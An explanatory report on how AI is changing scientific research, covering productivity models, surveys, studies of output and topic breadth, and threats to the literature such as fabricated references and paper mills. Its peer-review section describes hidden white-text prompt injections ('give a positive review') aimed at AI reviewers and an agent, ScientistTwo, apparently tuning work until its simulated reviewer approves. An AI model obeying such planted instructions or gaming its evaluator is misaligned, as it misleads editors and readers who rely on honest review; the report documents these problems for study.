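Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), build their model around this kind of choice. They treat new ideas as combinations of existing ones. With *A* existing ideas, there are 2^*A* − 1 possible combinations, so 50 ideas already give more than a thousand trillion. Researchers can examine only a tiny fraction of these. They assume that the number of combinations researchers can usefully search grows only in proportion to *A*, while the total grows exponentially.

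The process has four stages. In the example of a search for a drug, a team notices that no known molecule binds to a faulty protein, thinks of a type of molecule that might, designs particular candidates and tests them. Output per scientist is:

output = *α* × *βA* × *γ* × *δ*

Here *α* is the chance that the team finds a question in a given period, and *βA* is the chance that it finds an idea worth developing. *γ* is the chance that a design passes its test, and *δ* is the number of tests a scientist can do in that period. If AI raises *γ* from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected number of tests needed to find a design that passes falls from 10,000 to 100.

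That gain is larger than the speed-up formula would allow, because the formula assumes that the laboratory work stays the same. If better designs cut the laboratory work by a factor *q*, then:

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*)/*q* + *f*/*k*)

Suppose the ten-month project spends its four laboratory months testing 40 compounds, and AI picks ten that are as likely as the 40 to include a good one. Laboratory time falls to one month, *q* is 4, and the speed-up is about 6.3, well above the earlier ceiling of 2.5. This potential to reduce the number of experiments is the best reason to doubt pessimistic uses of Amdahl's law.

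Experience with AlphaFold suggests that *q* doesn't rise automatically. Experimenters kept depositing protein structures at about the same rate after its release. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli in which specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret the predictions. Better predictions made new projects worth starting, which is good for science but means laboratories still have plenty of work.

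Agrawal and colleagues treat human judgement, the ability to see what an actual or possible state of the world means in practice and for people's values, as indispensable at several stages of research. Scientists use it in abduction, when they guess at an explanation for a surprising fact. The researchers expect abduction to be hard for AI where data are sparse, partly because scientists rely on knowledge they can't put into words. Trade-offs also require judgement. A model can list the best available combinations of a drug's effectiveness and safety, but somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

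This is a working assumption for roughly the next ten years, and Agrawal and colleagues don't rule out AI eventually matching human judgement. Parts of it already look dated. In their March 2026 paper, they expect mathematicians to supply the high-level intuition that guides AI towards a proof, yet most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. They also use the ARC puzzles as a model case of abduction, and GPT-6 Astra has since almost completely solved a later set in that series. The argument about trade-offs has held up better because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. For example, people may want to decide for themselves how much risk a patient should bear.

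### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best survey evidence on where research now gets stuck. This September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, which shares its title with the NBER paper, combines a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models.

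The scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, the same work would take about 33 hours, making them about 1.2 times as fast. Checking AI's output may reduce this gain. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If the seven-hour figure doesn't already account for this, someone who spends a quarter of the saved time on checking saves just over five hours.

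About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The bottleneck argument predicts this growth, because a backlog grows when ideas arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the work AI may still do poorly holds discovery back.

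The survey can't establish how much of this AI caused. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and few people can accurately estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. A longer backlog also isn't always bad. If AI adds 100 weak hypotheses to a list of ten good ones, the laboratory loses nothing as long as somebody can still find the ten.

The way scientists use AI would also help explain a modest speed-up. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages, but they aren't usually what delays a biology project. Even so, 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for such a plan are probably more optimistic than their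 colleagues.

### Is the delay at the tollbooth?

Some critics think the bottleneck is outside the laboratory. The Transmitter's *From bench to bot* quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who compare current policy to widening a motorway when the queue is at a tollbooth. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, which reprints part of their essay, reports that the number of published papers doubles every 12 years while progress has been constant or slowing. If the extra papers have not sped up progress, tools that make papers easier to write may only cause longer delays, starting with peer review.

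In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the way institutions fund and reward scientists. He cites a former US National Institutes of Health official who estimates that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. Grant applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to more than 100, and researchers receive their first major independent grant at an average age of 45.

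If AI could do nothing about the 45%, no scientist's output could rise to more than 2.2 times its current level. AI can help with forms, but that may not help science much. When every applicant can write a proposal in a day, funders receive more proposals but have no more money to give, so each applicant's chances fall and everyone applies more often. The time saved on each application then goes into writing more of them. A funder could end this without AI by shortening its forms or awarding longer grants.

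Kapoor and Narayanan also accuse AI companies, funders and policymakers of being oblivious to the real bottlenecks. That is no longer fair to all of them, since Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and funders. The analogy is also weaker in fields where the slow step is clearly physical. For example, better grant rules would not shorten the time it takes to learn from a clinical trial whether patients live longer.

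### Automating the laboratory

Proponents of the autonomy view answer the bottleneck argument by pointing out that robots can do laboratory work too. If a robotic laboratory runs day and night and an agent chooses each experiment, much of the time in 1 − *f* moves into *f*. Closed-loop systems such as the yeast laboratory at Chalmers already work this way on narrow questions.

How much robots can speed up an experiment depends on how much of its time is spent on handling. Suppose a cell experiment takes two weeks but needs only ten hours of handling. A robot that did the handling instantly would barely shorten the experiment, though it could run hundreds of them side by side. Robots therefore increase the number of projects more easily than they shorten each one. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation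 still covers a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, that it becomes much harder with animals, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

The largest public bet on this reply is the US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?*, quotes the order's plan for AI agents that would "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs". The mission is meant to connect the country's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

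The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, has so far announced mostly preparations. In February 2026 it set up a consortium with private partners and published 26 challenges in areas such as the power grid and nuclear security. In March it offered $293 million for research teams, as MeriTalk reported. On 22 July the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) introduced nearly 300 projects, and the same day the department put its partners' commitments at more than $800 million. The mission's director, Darío Gil, promised FedScoop "quite a lot of results this year", but the first things he listed were supercomputers, software and a framework for agents. Projects chosen in July can hardly produce major discoveries by December, so the mission is not yet evidence for either view.

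Its goal is also less radical than the order's language. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. Under the speed-up formula, AI could achieve this doubling by making the work that takes up 60% of research time six times faster, without changing laboratory work or choosing any research questions. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) describes the platform as one of the most exquisite "scientific instruments humans have ever built".

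Success will depend partly on the work that AI doesn't do. The American Institute of Physics has reported criticism that the same administration terminated billions of dollars in grants and dismissed leading scientists. If laboratories and the people in them are the bottleneck, losing them could offset some of the gains from the new computers.

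## How has the use of AI changed what scientists produce and study?

The Genesis Mission's goal of doubling research productivity assumes that AI makes scientists more productive. Some of the best-known evidence for this came in late 2024 from a paper by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to The Decoder's summary, the student claimed that research teams using an AI tool at a large American company produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

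The paper had not been through peer review, but it spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and that The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it. Then Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, took concerns about its data to the university. On 16 May 2025, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The preprint archive arXiv later removed the paper, according to The Atlantic's podcast episode *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), which now carries an editor's note about it.

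MIT has kept the outcome of its review confidential, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong with the paper. They could hardly have found out themselves, because the paper was about a single unnamed company. Most other evidence on the subject comes from published papers, which anyone can count, although the counts are harder to interpret.

### Three times as many papers

The largest quantitative study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It analyses 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

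To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, on examples from AI journals and conferences and on a random sample of other papers. BERT then classified each paper by its title and abstract, and flagged 310,957 (0.75%). Experts labelled a sample of papers without seeing BERT's answers, and BERT scored an F1 of 0.875 against their labels. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged papers that really used AI) and recall (the share of papers using AI that BERT flagged). A score of 0.875 could mean that both were 87.5%, in which case about 39,000 flagged papers would be mistakes. That is tolerable when comparing averages.

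A bigger problem is that the study defines AI too broadly. One of the most common methods in the flagged papers is principal component analysis, a statistical technique, more than a century old, for summarising data.

Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of the citation gap comes from the number of papers, since AI users received only about 1.6 times as many citations per paper (4.84 ÷ 3.02). AI users also first led a project 1.37 years earlier. The table gives some of the underlying averages, and its physics figures come from Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

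| Average | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |
| Citations per physicist per year | 183 | 51 |

### Did AI cause the difference?

Able scientists may take up new methods first, and rich laboratories can afford the programmers and large datasets that AI needs. Both groups would publish more than average even without AI. Hao and colleagues found that AI users' advantage remained when they compared scientists whose early careers looked similar, which they take as a sign that AI itself contributes. But scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition or later join different laboratories, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI is the cause.

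Part of the gap may also come from how the study classifies scientists. The career analysis counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, someone with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of at least one AI paper, and someone with 30 papers a 20% chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be over-represented among AI users even if AI had no effect on their output.

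The leadership result has a similar weakness, because smaller teams could explain some of the 1.37 years. Hao and colleagues treat a paper's last author as the project's leader, the usual convention in these fields. Teams that used AI averaged 5.6 members and the others 6.9, so a larger share of the people on AI teams were last authors. The career analysis also leaves out scientists who were still publishing after 2022, because their final status was unclear, so it provides almost no evidence about chatbots.

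The study by Hao and colleagues covers 35 years of conventional machine learning, eight years of deep learning and only about two years of generative AI. They describe their analysis of the generative AI period as preliminary. Their results are mainly about AI as a method of data analysis, used by people who chose their own questions.

### A narrower range of topics

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. From each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others. They found the centre *c* of each group and measured the distance to the paper *p* furthest from it:

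knowledge extent = max over *i* of |*p*ᵢ − *c*|

They repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

The difference of almost 5% is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI, although it is often reported as AI shrinking science. Other papers outnumber AI papers by more than 130 to one, so a compact cluster of AI papers need not make science as a whole narrower. It could even make science broader if the cluster covered subjects that nobody could study before. AI papers also share a vocabulary of networks, training and prediction, which probably makes their vectors more similar regardless of topic.

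Knowledge extent also depends on a single outlying paper in each thousand, so Hao and colleagues used a second measure, entropy, which reflects how evenly all the papers are spread. It also showed AI papers to be more concentrated. They found that the amount of available data helped explain why some topics attract more AI than others, while a topic's earlier impact and its priority for funders hardly mattered.

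Their other main result is a 22% fall in what they call engagement. Suppose *n* papers cite the same earlier paper, and *k* pairs of those *n* papers also cite each other. Then:

engagement = *k* ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Ten papers make 45 possible pairs. If nine of those pairs cite each other, engagement is 20%, and a 22% reduction would leave about seven pairs. Hao and colleagues conclude that researchers gather around popular AI papers in "lonely crowds" without building on one another's work.

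Low engagement may partly have a more harmless explanation, which is that a useful instrument is spreading between fields. Papers that cite an AI paper cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cite a non-AI paper. A geologist and a cardiologist who use the same image-recognition method would both cite the paper that introduced it, but would have no reason to cite each other.

### Language models and preprints

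Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots more directly in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what machine-written text looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. The detector treats each sentence of a new abstract as a mixture:

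P(sentence) = (1 − *α*) × P(sentence | human) + *α* × P(sentence | language model)

It then finds the *α* that best fits the abstract. If *α* is above a threshold, such as 0.1, the abstract counts as AI-assisted, and its authors count as users of language models from that month on. Kusumegi and colleagues compared how many preprints these authors posted before and after, relative to similar authors with no flagged abstracts:

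| Archive | Rise in output, all users | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The arXiv figures exclude core AI research, which was growing fast anyway. The pattern across groups makes sense if language models mainly save time on writing, since that would most help scientists who have to write in a second language.

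But the method exaggerates the rise. In May 2026 Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed why in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. The month before an author's first flagged abstract is by definition a month without one, and months without flagged abstracts tend to be months with few papers. Any later month then looks productive by comparison. In the simplest case, if a share *p* of papers gets flagged and language models have no effect at all, the method will still find:

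apparent rise in output = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) − 1

At *p* = 0.2, that is 25%. Renault and colleagues then ran their version of the original analysis on arXiv data and found a rise of about 43%. They also tried meaningless flags, and found a rise of about 45% when they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", and about 35% when they flagged papers at random. With the real detector, they found a rise of about 12% even in a period before ChatGPT existed.

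Kusumegi and colleagues replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain the whole result. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as the detector, output was about 13% higher after real flags than after random ones. They also used 2023 abstracts to identify LLM users, then compared those users' output in early 2024 with early 2022. This comparison avoids the timing problem and showed a 17% rise. A deliberately cautious comparison, with future users in the control group, gave 7%. With a stricter detector, the 13% and 17% figures rise to 20% and 25%.

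Authors who use language models probably post roughly 7 to 25% more preprints, well below the original estimates. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, which would also fit a gain of this size. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused the rise, and scientists may start using them because they already have several papers to finish. All the data predate the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026, whose effects could be much larger.

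This dispute went much better than the one over the MIT paper because Kusumegi and colleagues had released their code and anonymised data, and anyone can download arXiv's records. Three outside economists could therefore rebuild the analysis and find its weak point within months.

### Polished writing and wider reading

Complex, polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by sentence and word length, and quality by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

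This doesn't mean that using a language model makes research worse. The detector most easily catches abstracts that authors hardly edited, and those authors may also be careless about their experiments. Many good preprints from 2023 would also still have been under review in June 2024. Whatever the reason, fluent writing no longer helps editors pick out good papers.

Scientists seem to be reading a wider range of work. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open 26% more books than those who came through Google, and slightly newer and less-cited papers. Authors who used language models also cited 12% more books, and their references were about four and a half months more recent. Many researchers had expected the opposite, since a model trained on the literature might keep recommending the most famous papers.

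Citing a wider range of work is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because a chemist can do so while studying the same few well-documented molecules as other chemists.

### Why AI might narrow science

The best-known argument that AI will narrow science came before most of this evidence. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compare AI-driven science to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI and neglect the rest. They cite a precedent from social science. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on self-reports, which are easy to collect online, and less on observing behaviour.

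Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, also describe a "monoculture of knowers", in which AI replaces people whose different backgrounds would have led them to notice different mistakes. They think scientists may not notice either change. Scientists who test thousands of hypotheses with AI may believe they are exploring everything, when they are exploring only what AI can test. Better models would not remove this danger and could make it worse, because scientists would trust them more.

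*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites evidence that AI-assisted grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health are more likely to win funding but differ less from earlier research. Individual applicants therefore have an incentive to use AI, even if doing so harms their field.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) examined the argument with a simulation in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. Each simulated research team makes *N* yes-or-no decisions, such as which animal to test a drug on. The value of each decision *dᵢ* depends on *K* of the others, and the quality of the whole strategy is the average:

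*f*(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *φᵢ*(*dᵢ*, the *K* decisions that affect it)

A team can settle each decision separately when *K* is zero, but when *K* is large, a change that helps one team may harm another. Teams can experiment, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI about the decisions that involve computation.

In a model of research teams, an AI that gave every team the same advice helped only if the teams' computational decisions were largely independent of their other decisions and they used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped in the same limited cases. Advice that took account of each team's other decisions helped much more widely. The model used no data from real laboratories, but the results suggest that whether AI narrows research depends on how people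 build and use it.

### AlphaFold as a counterexample

Some evidence suggests that AI is broadening research. Ding and colleagues analysed more than a million papers and scored each for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with later citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools stood out for unusual combinations of earlier knowledge, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new concepts. Part of the advantage may come from AI being fashionable, since AI papers attract citations anyway. Even if individual papers combine ideas in unusual ways, they can still cluster around the same topics.

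AlphaFold is a better counterexample because researchers can compare the same field before and after its release. Hill and Stein found that research on proteins without a known structure grew faster than research on proteins with one, and Sun and colleagues found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped. Sun and colleagues also found that, in the wider biology that uses protein structures, the share of papers on genes with no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend by 2025. Attention to neglected human genes, which had been falling, stabilised.

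Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive of protein structures. They compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with proteins it predicts badly, controlling for other differences between them. For proteins already in the archive, new experimental structures rose by 64% when AlphaFold had a full, confident prediction. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and the proteins that experimenters did solve for the first time were more often close relatives of solved ones. Structures showing proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules became more common, while new protein families and new folds became rarer.

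The two studies disagree partly because they define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel if it falls outside every group of similar sequences already studied, with 70% similarity as the limit. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one can therefore be novel in their study, but Mohnen and Gans would consider it close to known proteins. Sun and colleagues also compare the field with its own past, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other. AlphaFold seems to have encouraged biologists to study proteins slightly different from those they knew, but there is little sign that it led them to the least familiar ones.

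### If agents chose the topics

None of these studies measured science in which AI agents choose the topics, so any prediction has to extrapolate from scientists who used AI as an instrument. Those scientists also had reasons besides the available data to choose a question, such as curiosity, a patient or an argument with a rival. An agent that needs data to work on and a score to improve would probably favour subjects with plenty of data even more, as Fujimura's agents did.

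Agents in different laboratories could also make the same choice without knowing it. If *L* laboratories each pick one of *m* equally attractive questions at random, then:

expected number of different questions = *m* × (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*L*)

If 100 laboratories each picked one of 1,000 attractive questions at random, they would study about 95 different ones. If all their agents preferred the same 50, they would study about 43, and more than half of the projects would duplicate another laboratory's question. Using models from different companies might not reduce the duplication much, given how similar their hypotheses were in the experiment by Bisht and colleagues.

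Agents could avoid duplicating work more easily than people can if laboratories let them see what other agents were working on. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues suggests also giving each agent the unpublished results, equipment and failures of its own laboratory, so that the same model might produce different suggestions in different laboratories.

Mohnen and Gans point to a slower problem that arises because the results of current experiments become training data for future AI models. If agents keep choosing experiments near existing data, later models will be more accurate in those areas, which will strengthen the reason to experiment there again. A laboratory that solves the structure of a protein far from existing data helps improve future models but gets little of the benefit itself.

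From 2000 to 2017, the US Protein Structure Initiative deliberately chose targets from large protein families with no known structure. Fewer than 3% of its targets produced structures in the public archive, each costing roughly $66,000 to $138,000. An AI agent told to get the most results for its budget would have chosen easier proteins, and AlphaFold would have had fewer unfamiliar structures to train on.

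## What happens to the scientific literature when research is produced automatically at scale?

In February 2026 the Singapore company Analemma ran a live demonstration of an agent system called FARS (Fully Automated Research System). According to the technology site Stuff, FARS wrote 166 machine-learning papers in about 417 hours for roughly $1,100, or less than $7 each. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the preprint archive arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. At FARS's price, producing that many papers would cost about $270,000. The demonstration did not measure the papers' quality, and a careful reader still needs hours to judge whether a paper is good.

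### How more tests produce more false findings

Honest researchers who make no mistakes still publish some false findings. By convention, many fields accept a result if chance alone would produce one like it no more than 5% of the time, so about one false hypothesis in 20 passes the test. A well-designed study might detect 80% of true effects, a figure known as its power. As with laboratory tests of an agent's ideas, the share of positive results that are true depends on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with:

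| | 1,000 hypotheses, 10% true | 100,000 hypotheses, 1% true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass | 80 of 100 | 800 of 1,000 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 45 of 900 | 4,950 of 99,000 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 64% | 14% |

The share of positive results that are true falls because the hypotheses are less likely to be true, not because more of them are tested. If 10% of the 100,000 hypotheses were true, 64% of the positive results would still be true. Worse hypotheses are likely when tests cost almost nothing and nobody has a reason to drop the implausible hypotheses first.

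The second column also contains ten times as many true findings as the first. Repeating the test on new data would separate many of them from the false ones. After one repeat, 640 true and about 250 false findings would remain, so 72% would be true. A second repeat would raise that share to 98%. The harm is greatest where nobody repeats the test, or where everyone uses the same data.

Researchers often reuse data from NHANES, a US health survey that interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year round. Its latest round has more than 700 variables, which free software can download directly. These form about 245,000 pairs, and even if none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance.

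Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that use NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Twenty-eight of the papers were about depression, which they linked to factors such as vitamin C intake, blood cadmium and poor dental health. Each result passed the 5% test on its own. Suchak and colleagues then treated them as 28 tests of related questions and applied a standard correction. For the result with the *i*-th smallest *p*-value out of *m*, it is essentially:

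corrected *p* = *p* × (*m* ÷ *i*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*)

With 28 results, the sum in the last bracket is 3.93. The weakest result, for blood pressure, had a *p*-value of 0.044, which the correction raises to 0.173, far above the limit of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 links stayed below the limit after correction. The other 15 are not necessarily false, since physical activity failed the corrected test in one paper and passed it in another. But the correction is lenient in one respect, because it counts only published tests and nobody knows how many others the researchers ran.

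Researchers can also choose which years to analyse. The ten survey rounds from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 unbroken stretches, and someone who tries several can report whichever gives the best result. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Suchak and colleagues cannot tell which of the other ten had a good reason for leaving years out.

AI's part in the surge is uncertain. The number of papers had already risen eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so chatbots can't have started the surge. They may well have helped sustain it, because language models can easily write papers that follow a template.

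### References to papers that do not exist

A language model can write a reference as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit the context. The result may have a plausible title, the names of real experts and a likely date, even though the paper does not exist. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that this happened to him. He used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references because he knew the risk, but a journal editor still found a fake one.

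Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real publications. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in databases. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022, so they used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.2 to 0.4% of references on arXiv, on bioRxiv and in PubMed Central's journal articles, and 1.9% on SSRN, the social-science archive. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

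Topaz's own audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central is far higher, equivalent to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. The methods probably explain much of the gap, since Topaz's team tried to identify individual fakes while Zhao and colleagues measured a statistical excess that could include other new kinds of error. Both audits found steep growth, so it is much more certain that fabricated references are increasing than how common they are.

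Fabricated references also appear in conference papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of those it scanned. Each paper had three to five reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that 2.3% of the papers at one 2026 conference had at least one fabricated reference, though most of the references that first looked suspicious turned out to contain ordinary errors.

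Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of references failed to match, so a few careless authors could not have caused it all. Even journal editors have cited fake references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) describes an opinion piece on academic freedom by a journal's two editors. The journal's publisher is now investigating the piece.

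AI models may already be inventing fewer references. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports on a Stanford test from November 2026 in which the newest models hardly ever did so. Because papers take months to appear, journals will keep publishing older models' mistakes for a while. A more serious fault is a real reference that does not support the claim attached to it. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common, and a database lookup cannot detect it.

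### What AI adds to paper mills

A paper mill is a covert business that sells low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to people who need publications for their careers. Mills existed long before ChatGPT, but AI lowers their costs. Software can detect text that a mill reuses, but a language model can word every paper differently. Open datasets also help mills by providing real measurements, so they don't have to invent any.

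Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for signs of this across 36 health and biomedical data sources. They used the growth in papers on each source from 2014 to 2022 to forecast later numbers, then compared the forecasts with the actual counts. For nine sources, the number of papers exceeded the forecast by more than chance would explain. Papers on these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. Titles also became more alike. The share of titles containing "trends" rose from 20% to 69% among papers on CDC WONDER, an American collection of public-health data.

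Mills did not necessarily produce all 11,577 papers, since a data source can become popular for good reasons and honest researchers also use AI to write faster. But the number of papers on CDC WONDER grew 17-fold, while the number mentioning genomics, the comparison group, grew only 1.4-fold over the same period. Topaz found a more specific warning sign in one journal, where the same two names appeared on 11 papers within a year. The papers covered unrelated subjects and contained a total of 15 fabricated references.

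### Reviewers who use AI, and authors who try to trick it

Submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years before September 2024, then doubled again in only two. Conferences are growing just as fast. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing body to 28,000 people. Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing without pay, which gives them a reason to hand it to a chatbot.

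Many peer reviewers use language models. Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted to at least one forbidden use.

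The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. This is only weak evidence that AI reviewing is harmless, because so many people broke the rules that the two groups behaved less differently than the policies intended. Fewer than one in ten of the conference's reviewers answered the survey, and those who did may not be typical.

AI reviewing gives authors a new way to cheat. An author can hide an instruction such as "give a positive review" in white text on a white page. A person can't see it, but a language model given the file reads it and may follow it. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found such instructions in 17 preprints. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) shows that they had reached published papers by November 2026. Software can remove hidden text before a model reads the paper, so this trick should be easy to stop.

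It is harder to stop authors from practising on AI reviewers. If many journals rely on the same few models, an author can revise a paper until one of those models approves it. ScientistTwo seems to have learned to get approval from its own simulated reviewer in this way. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes the same weakness more generally.

Human review is not a high standard either. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The two Harvard researchers found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite conflicting results. For 119 articles in one medical journal, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But two editors of a cardiology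 journal, who did not know which reviews came from AI, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Models differ and improve, which could explain part of the disagreement. Even a model that writes excellent reviews of honest papers may be easy for a dishonest author to manipulate.

### How errors return to later research

Scientists and AI agents both build on published findings. If a conclusion depends on *k* independent findings, and each has a probability *q* of being true, then:

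chance that all the findings are true = *q*^*k*

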